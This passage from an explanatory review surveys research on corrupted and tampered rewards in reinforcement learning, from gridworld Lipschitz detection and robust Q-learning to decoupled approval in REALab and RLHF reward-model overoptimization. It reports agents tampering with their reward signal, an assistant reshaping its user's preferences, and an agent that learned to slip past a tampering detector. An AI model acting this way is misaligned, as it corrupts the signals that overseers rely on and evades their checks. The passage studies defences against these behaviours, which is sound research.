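The results table lists a "corrupt reward" of 64 for the corrected agent, but the raw observed rewards on the best path add up to 67, because one cell shows 11 instead of 8. The 64 is probably the return after repair.

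Repair made a modest difference even here. An agent that avoided the two marked cells could have collected 61, so the lower bounds added only 3 points out of 64. The bounds did not need to be exact, because the path through a false cell remains the best one as long as the repaired reward is above 5.

### The limits of two 25-cell worlds

The guarantee assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy for the lower bounds, but the proofs do not show that PPO will find one when the repaired rewards vary between trajectories. In the experiments on these grids, PPO did find one, though training took roughly twice as long.

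Everything else about the grids favours the method. The authors chose the rewards and supplied a distance that fits them exactly, and the false rewards stand out clearly. The theory predicts success under these conditions, so a success is weak evidence that the method would work in worlds where the designers are less sure of the distance.

The trajectory version has little room for error in OnTheWay. If the designers had been more cautious and counted each step as 2 instead of 1, the original detection algorithm would still find both false cells, because on the full list each would conflict with four honest cells and no honest cell would have more than two violations. On the best path, however, the false cell would conflict only with the centre cell, so each would have one violation. The trajectory version could then mark the centre as corrupt and leave the false reward of 11 in place.

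Larger tasks pose problems that are absent from both grids. In a game played from screen images, the agent may never see the same state twice, and the number of steps between two images is a poor guide to how similar their rewards should be. The software package *safe grid gym*, written by one of the four authors, offers somewhat richer tests by giving learning agents a standard interface to DeepMind's AI safety gridworlds, which include a boat race.

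### What happened to the proposals

The authors listed three main directions for further work: learning the distance instead of writing it by hand, weakening the assumptions, and giving the agent a memory. A memory would most directly address the weakness of the trajectory version, because the agent could compare a suspicious state with honest ones from earlier trajectories. Ties would become rarer and the bounds tighter, but the agent would have to store the states and make more comparisons.

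The paper seems to have no direct sequel. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) cite it only as background in *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning*. They added random bonuses and penalties to the reward of a simulated robot arm to see whether the arm would learn faster, and they say they are not trying to recover the unaltered reward.

Later work comes closest to the suggestion about asking a supervisor. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author with the 2019 paper, studies an agent that can learn about its reward only by asking an expert expensive questions. In its example, a robot collects food without knowing which foods its owner likes. Two routes could be the best, and both include the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot has no reason to ask about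 either. Asking about the apple and the corn is enough to choose between the routes.

The method keeps a set of policies that might be optimal and finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then asks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty the most. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the method's regret was 2.4, compared with 11.8 for randomly chosen questions. The calculation is slow, and a run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

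This is a better rule than asking about the state with the widest gap. In Corners, only the false corners have a gap, so an agent following the widest-gap rule would ask about them. The answers would not change the best path, which is the same whether a corner is worth 6 or 7. However, Lindner and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper or consider false rewards. They assume that the expert's answers are correct apart from random noise. Their agent also needs a measure of similarity between states, which they supplied by hand in their grid experiments.

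The robot explorer in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) uses a similar rule. For each question it could send to a human operator, it estimates how much more reward it would collect if the answer led it to change its route, so a question that could not change the route has no value. Combining such a rule with the Lipschitz bounds would be straightforward in a small grid, but neither paper does this.

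Learning the distance is the harder proposal, since the agent has only the observed rewards to learn it from. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a language model can learn to write responses that a reward model overrates. The reward model learns a compressed representation of the responses, and the method flags those that lie unusually far from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The designers therefore don't have to specify the distance themselves. But the method looks for unusual responses, whereas the 2019 algorithm looks for a reward that conflicts with those of similar states. The method could therefore also flag an unusual response that deserves its high reward.

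According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), older anomaly detection methods rely on simple states or fixed constraints and are insufficient for today's language models. The survey argues that detection now has to examine the meaning of a model's output and its internal activity. The number of steps between grid cells has no obvious equivalent for language models, and the 2019 guarantees would apply only if there were a suitable measure of distance between responses.

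## From 2019 to 2026: corruption budgets, tampering and learned rewards

The 2019 method finds false rewards by comparing different states. If a state's reward is false only occasionally, an agent can instead compare several readings from that state. This doesn't require a distance between states, but it does require a corruption budget, a limit on the total amount or share of the agent's reward observations that are false.

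### Counting corrupted episodes

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that plays many episodes of fixed length. Rewards and transitions follow the same probabilities in most episodes, but an adversary chooses them in the other C. The agent knows neither C nor which episodes are corrupted. Corruption in the first episodes can do lasting damage, because standard algorithms do much of their exploring then and may never retry a good action that looked bad.

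Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel and gives each a different share of the data. Learner ℓ receives each episode with probability about 1/2^ℓ. If eight episodes are corrupt, the third learner receives only about one of them on average. It learns slowly, since it gets about an eighth of the data, but its estimates are more reliable. The algorithm uses those estimates to rule out bad actions, and the faster learners may choose only among the actions that remain.

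Corruption still increases the agent's regret. Over T episodes, C of them corrupted, the upper bound on regret is (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring factors that depend on the size of the environment. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduces this bound to √T + C, also without telling the agent the value of C. With 100 corrupted episodes in a million, the first formula gives 111,000 and the second 1,100.

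### A robust average for Q-learning

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) limits the share of corrupted rewards instead of their number. At any point in training, an adversary may have replaced up to a fraction ε of the rewards with numbers of any size.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each observation, it moves this estimate a small step towards

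r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In effect, the algorithm averages the rewards it observes, so a few extreme values can ruin its estimates. Suppose an action is worth 1 and the adversary replaces one reward in a hundred with −299. The average becomes 0.99 − 2.99 = −2. If the adversary also replaces one in a hundred rewards for an action worth −1 with 299, that action's average becomes 2, and the agent prefers the worse action. However small ε is, the adversary can make the errors arbitrarily large by using more extreme values.

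The robust version stores every reward it has observed for each pair of state and action. At each update, it does the following:

1. Split the stored rewards into two equal halves.
2. Sort the first half and choose a low and a high cut-off, so that a fraction ζ of the values lies beyond each. Here ζ is 8ε plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate.
3. In the second half, replace any value beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then take the average.
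4. If the average is implausibly large, reduce it to a preset limit.
5. Use the result in place of r in the Q-learning update.

In the example, ε is 0.01, so with a long history about 8 percent of the values lie beyond each cut-off. Even if every false reward were in the first half, only 2 percent of that half would be false, so both cut-offs are genuine rewards. The −299s in the second half therefore become 1s. The preset limit in step 4 protects the agent early in training, when it has too few observations for a reliable average, and in the rare cases where the average fails later.

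After T updates, with high probability, the largest error in any estimate is at most roughly

(initial error)/T + A/√T + B√ε,

where A and B depend on γ and the range of the genuine rewards, and A also contains logarithmic terms. More training shrinks the first two terms but not the third. The size of the false rewards does not appear, so the limit is the same whether they are −299 or −299 million.

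### The error that remains

Part of this error is unavoidable. Maity and Mitra (2026) prove in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that when genuine rewards are noisy, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √ε. As in the 2017 impossibility proof, they construct two worlds that produce the same observations but have different true values.

False rewards can be hard to tell from rare genuine ones. Suppose that one in a hundred of an action's observed rewards is 10 and the rest are 0. The action is worth 0.1 on average if the 10s are genuine and nothing if they are false. Knowing only that up to 1 percent of the rewards may be false is not enough to tell these cases apart, so any estimate of the action's value will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. If the genuine rewards have no noise, every genuine observation of an action has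 the same value, so the median is exactly right as long as fewer than half of the observations are false.

The 2024 algorithm assumes that the agent observes a reward for every state and action at each step. The 2026 version handles the more realistic case of one observation at a time, but its error limit grows if the agent rarely visits some states. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* removes this effect from the part of the error caused by false rewards. The agent collects a long batch of observations and computes robust averages from it before updating its estimates. The method also tolerates occasional false reports of the next state. In a simulated grid of 100 states, with up to 1 percent of the rewards replaced by minus one million, the batch method's estimates settled near the correct values, while those of ordinary Q-learning did not.

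All three versions take ε as an input. Designers who do not know ε can supply an upper bound, but the guaranteed error is then larger.

### Faults that never go away

These methods tolerate false observations but do not identify false states. In the Corners grid, a false corner shows a reward of 11 on every visit, so both cut-offs and the robust average are also 11, although the true reward is 6.

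Counting corrupted episodes does not help either, because the corner's reward is false in every episode, so C equals the number of episodes. For the agent that learned from the observed rewards, the reward was 5 too high on five steps of every episode, which adds 25 per episode to the total corruption. An agent can lose at most 16 per episode, so a regret bound that grows with the total corruption is higher than any possible loss.

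The 2019 algorithm has the opposite limitation, since it assumes that each state has a single, fixed observed reward. An agent could combine the two approaches by first computing a robust average for each state, which would remove occasional errors, and then searching the averages for Lipschitz violations to find permanent ones. However, the averages would still be slightly wrong, so the agent would have to allow for larger differences between states and would miss small spikes.

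### Rewards that the agent can alter

The agent can't affect which corners are false in the 2019 grid. In reward tampering, its actions change the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues left this case open in 2017. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings might learn to change the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

Interfering with the measurement of reward is also called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes it from other ways of exploiting a reward because it needs a different remedy, namely a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies the ways wireheading can happen when an agent is part of its environment and can modify its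 own components, and defines which agents are vulnerable to it.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that removes the incentive to tamper under certain conditions. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action in the current state. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximize approval at the current step. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later.

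An agent trained this way could still learn to tamper if tampering immediately raised its reward. Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and pressing a button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. If the agent requests a rating for the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The table shows the ratings it receives if it chooses each action half the time.

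| Action it asks about | Rating if it works | Rating if it presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Pressing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Working is now ahead by 1, the true difference. The agent still presses the button at first, but the extra 10 raises both averages equally and so gives it no reason to press more often.

The same reasoning works for a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy in proportion to the ratings. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating, π(k) the probability of choosing it, and c the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

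E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action carried out, which is independent of k. The product's second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as without tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If the agent could persuade the supervisor to approve of the button itself, the amount added would depend on the question, and the proof would fail. If the agent could replace every rating with a constant, the ratings would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. Their method differs from the decoupled feedback of 2017, in which the agent learned about other states rather than other actions in the same state.

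### The REALab experiment

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the current reward or rating, and the agent can change it by pushing or carrying a block. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. An agent that had already learned the task from true rewards provided the approval.

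An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The table gives the share of such episodes and the average true return.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, observed rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
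| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval alone, which reduced tampering from 78 percent to 26 or 18 percent. The approval agents also benefited from a supervisor that already knew how to do the task. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The agent trained on true rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, although it had nothing to gain by moving them, so some of the remaining cases are probably accidents.

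The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others and updates their estimates more often. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent.

The detector's results are a reason for caution about the 2019 approach. The detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering, penalized the agent and ended the episode when it rated tampering as likely. It detected every episode with tampering by an agent that had not been trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

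The 2019 algorithm has a similar gap because it misses false rewards that rise gradually from state to state. If an agent could influence its own false rewards, training on the repaired rewards would favour a gradual rise over a spike. Uesato and colleagues cite the method of Mancuso and colleagues among approaches that either need resource-intensive checks or leave the agent an incentive to tamper if the detector has a loophole.

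Tampering may also be less likely in this simulation than in practice. *REALab* (2020) acknowledges that the blocks are less central to the simulated tasks than people are to real ones. An agent can collect apples without going near a block, but a personal assistant can hardly do its job without affecting its user.

### False scores from a learned reward model

When developers train a language model on human preferences, its reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses that people have ranked. The observed reward is this network's score, and the true reward is how good people would judge the response to be.

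*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, uses outlier detection to look for responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. Training favors keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes keeping anything else, which should remove irrelevant features such as length.

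From the responses that the language model gave before reinforcement learning, the detector computes the average representation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new response with representation s is then

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose a representation has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 in the first gives D² = 0.25, but the same deviation in the second gives 25. The detector flags a response if fewer than 1 percent of ordinary responses should be that far away. With two numbers, the threshold for D² is about 9.2, so the detector would flag only the second deviation.

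Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to label responses as overrated if they were too cautious, off the point, or wordy and repetitive. Overrated responses were consistently much farther from the earlier responses than normal ones were. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and developers could use that rise to decide when to stop. Straight-line distance did not separate overrated from normal responses well. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were not a reliable sign of overrating.

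The false-alarm rate is less clear, and the paper's main text shows the separation in plots without reporting a measured rate. The 1 percent threshold assumes that ordinary representations are normally distributed. To make this approximately true, the method discards the most unusual earlier responses before measuring their spread. This narrows the reference group, so the detector may flag more than 1 percent of ordinary responses. The results also depend on labels from GPT-4, which could miss overrated responses of a kind not on its list.

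### Two ideas of distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a response is, whereas the 2019 distance limits how much true rewards can differ. The lower Lipschitz bound subtracts a distance from a neighbour's uncorrupted reward, so the false reward doesn't affect the result. Miao and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the response's own score, so a sufficiently overrated response can still outscore others. Developers also have to choose the multiple by experiment.

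The penalty helped most where overrating was more common. GPT-4 compared responses from a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty and the same model trained without it. On harmlessness prompts, it preferred the model trained with the penalty in 39.2 percent of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16.3 percent, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were close, at 28.2 and 24.2 percent.

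The 2019 algorithm would probably find few spikes in this representation. The reward model computes each score from the representation, so responses with similar representations usually get similar scores. If it overrates one response, it is likely to overrate nearby responses too. The inflated scores then rise gradually instead of spiking, so the 2019 algorithm cannot detect them.
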